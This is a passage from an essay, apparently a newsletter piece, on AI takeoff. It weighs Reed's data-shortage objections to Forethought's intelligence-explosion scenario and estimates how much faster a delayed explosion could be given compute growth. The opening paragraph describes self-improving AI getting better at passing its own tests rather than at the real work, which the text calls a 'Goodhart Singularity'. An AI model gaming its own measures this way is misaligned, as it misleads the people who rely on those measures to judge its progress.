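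Reed also doesn't think an isolated AI could make up for the missing practice, because it would have no way of telling whether it was improving. Software maintainers would reject nearly half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test, and programming is one of the easier things to grade. An AI that improved itself against its own tests would get better at passing them, but not necessarily at the work they are meant to measure. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

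His more speculative argument borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is any good depends on the preferences and knowledge of millions of people, which they reveal only when they choose. That information doesn't exist until someone offers the product, so no simulator, however intelligent, can look it up beforehand.

This is a strong case against the idea that AI could master the whole economy from inside a data centre. It is weaker against Forethought's third phase, in which AI learns on the job, as new employees do when they arrive with no data about the firm. The two sides disagree about how long this would take. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years. Transformer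 also cites a case study by Narayanan and Kapoor of self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety limits how fast each round of learning can go.

Reed also doubts that automated researchers could develop a general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought's plan to test each new method on unfamiliar digital tasks and a few real jobs seems a reasonable way to find one that transfers between digital tasks. Reed and Forethought disagree about whether the last step, to physical and social work, is small, and neither has much evidence.

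Most of Reed's argument, though, concerns what AI can do outside AI research, so it applies only after a software intelligence explosion has begun. An AI company has all the AI research problems it could want, and an explosion confined to that field could still be very fast.

### A later start with more computing power

If a shortage of data delays only the first phase, the explosion could be faster when it comes, because companies would keep building data centres in the meantime. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. If computing power grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, there would be 16 times as much of it after a two-year delay.

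Some of that might go on bigger models. If reaching human level after the delay took a training run 16 times larger, a compute-optimal model would have four times as many parameters, and each copy would cost four times as much to run. The company could then run four times as many AI researchers and give them 16 times as much computing power for experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so research would go

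4^0.55 × 16^0.45 ≈ 7.5

times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year from today would take about seven weeks. It would still end more than a year later than if it had started now, but people would have far less time to react once it began.

Seven weeks is almost certainly too short, because a single large training run can take that long and adding researchers can't speed it up much. During the delay, human researchers would also make some of the easier improvements that automated researchers would otherwise have found. The extra hardware isn't guaranteed either, because investors might stop paying for data centres if models stopped improving for two years. In that case, the delay wouldn't make the explosion any faster.

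The effect of a data limit also depends on how developers overcome it. They might build thousands of narrow training tasks for current methods. Their AI would then still use data inefficiently when the explosion began, and would face the full paradigm tax. If they instead found a way for AI to learn from as little data as people need, most of that tax would already be gone. The explosion would start later, but with more computing power and without its main data problem.
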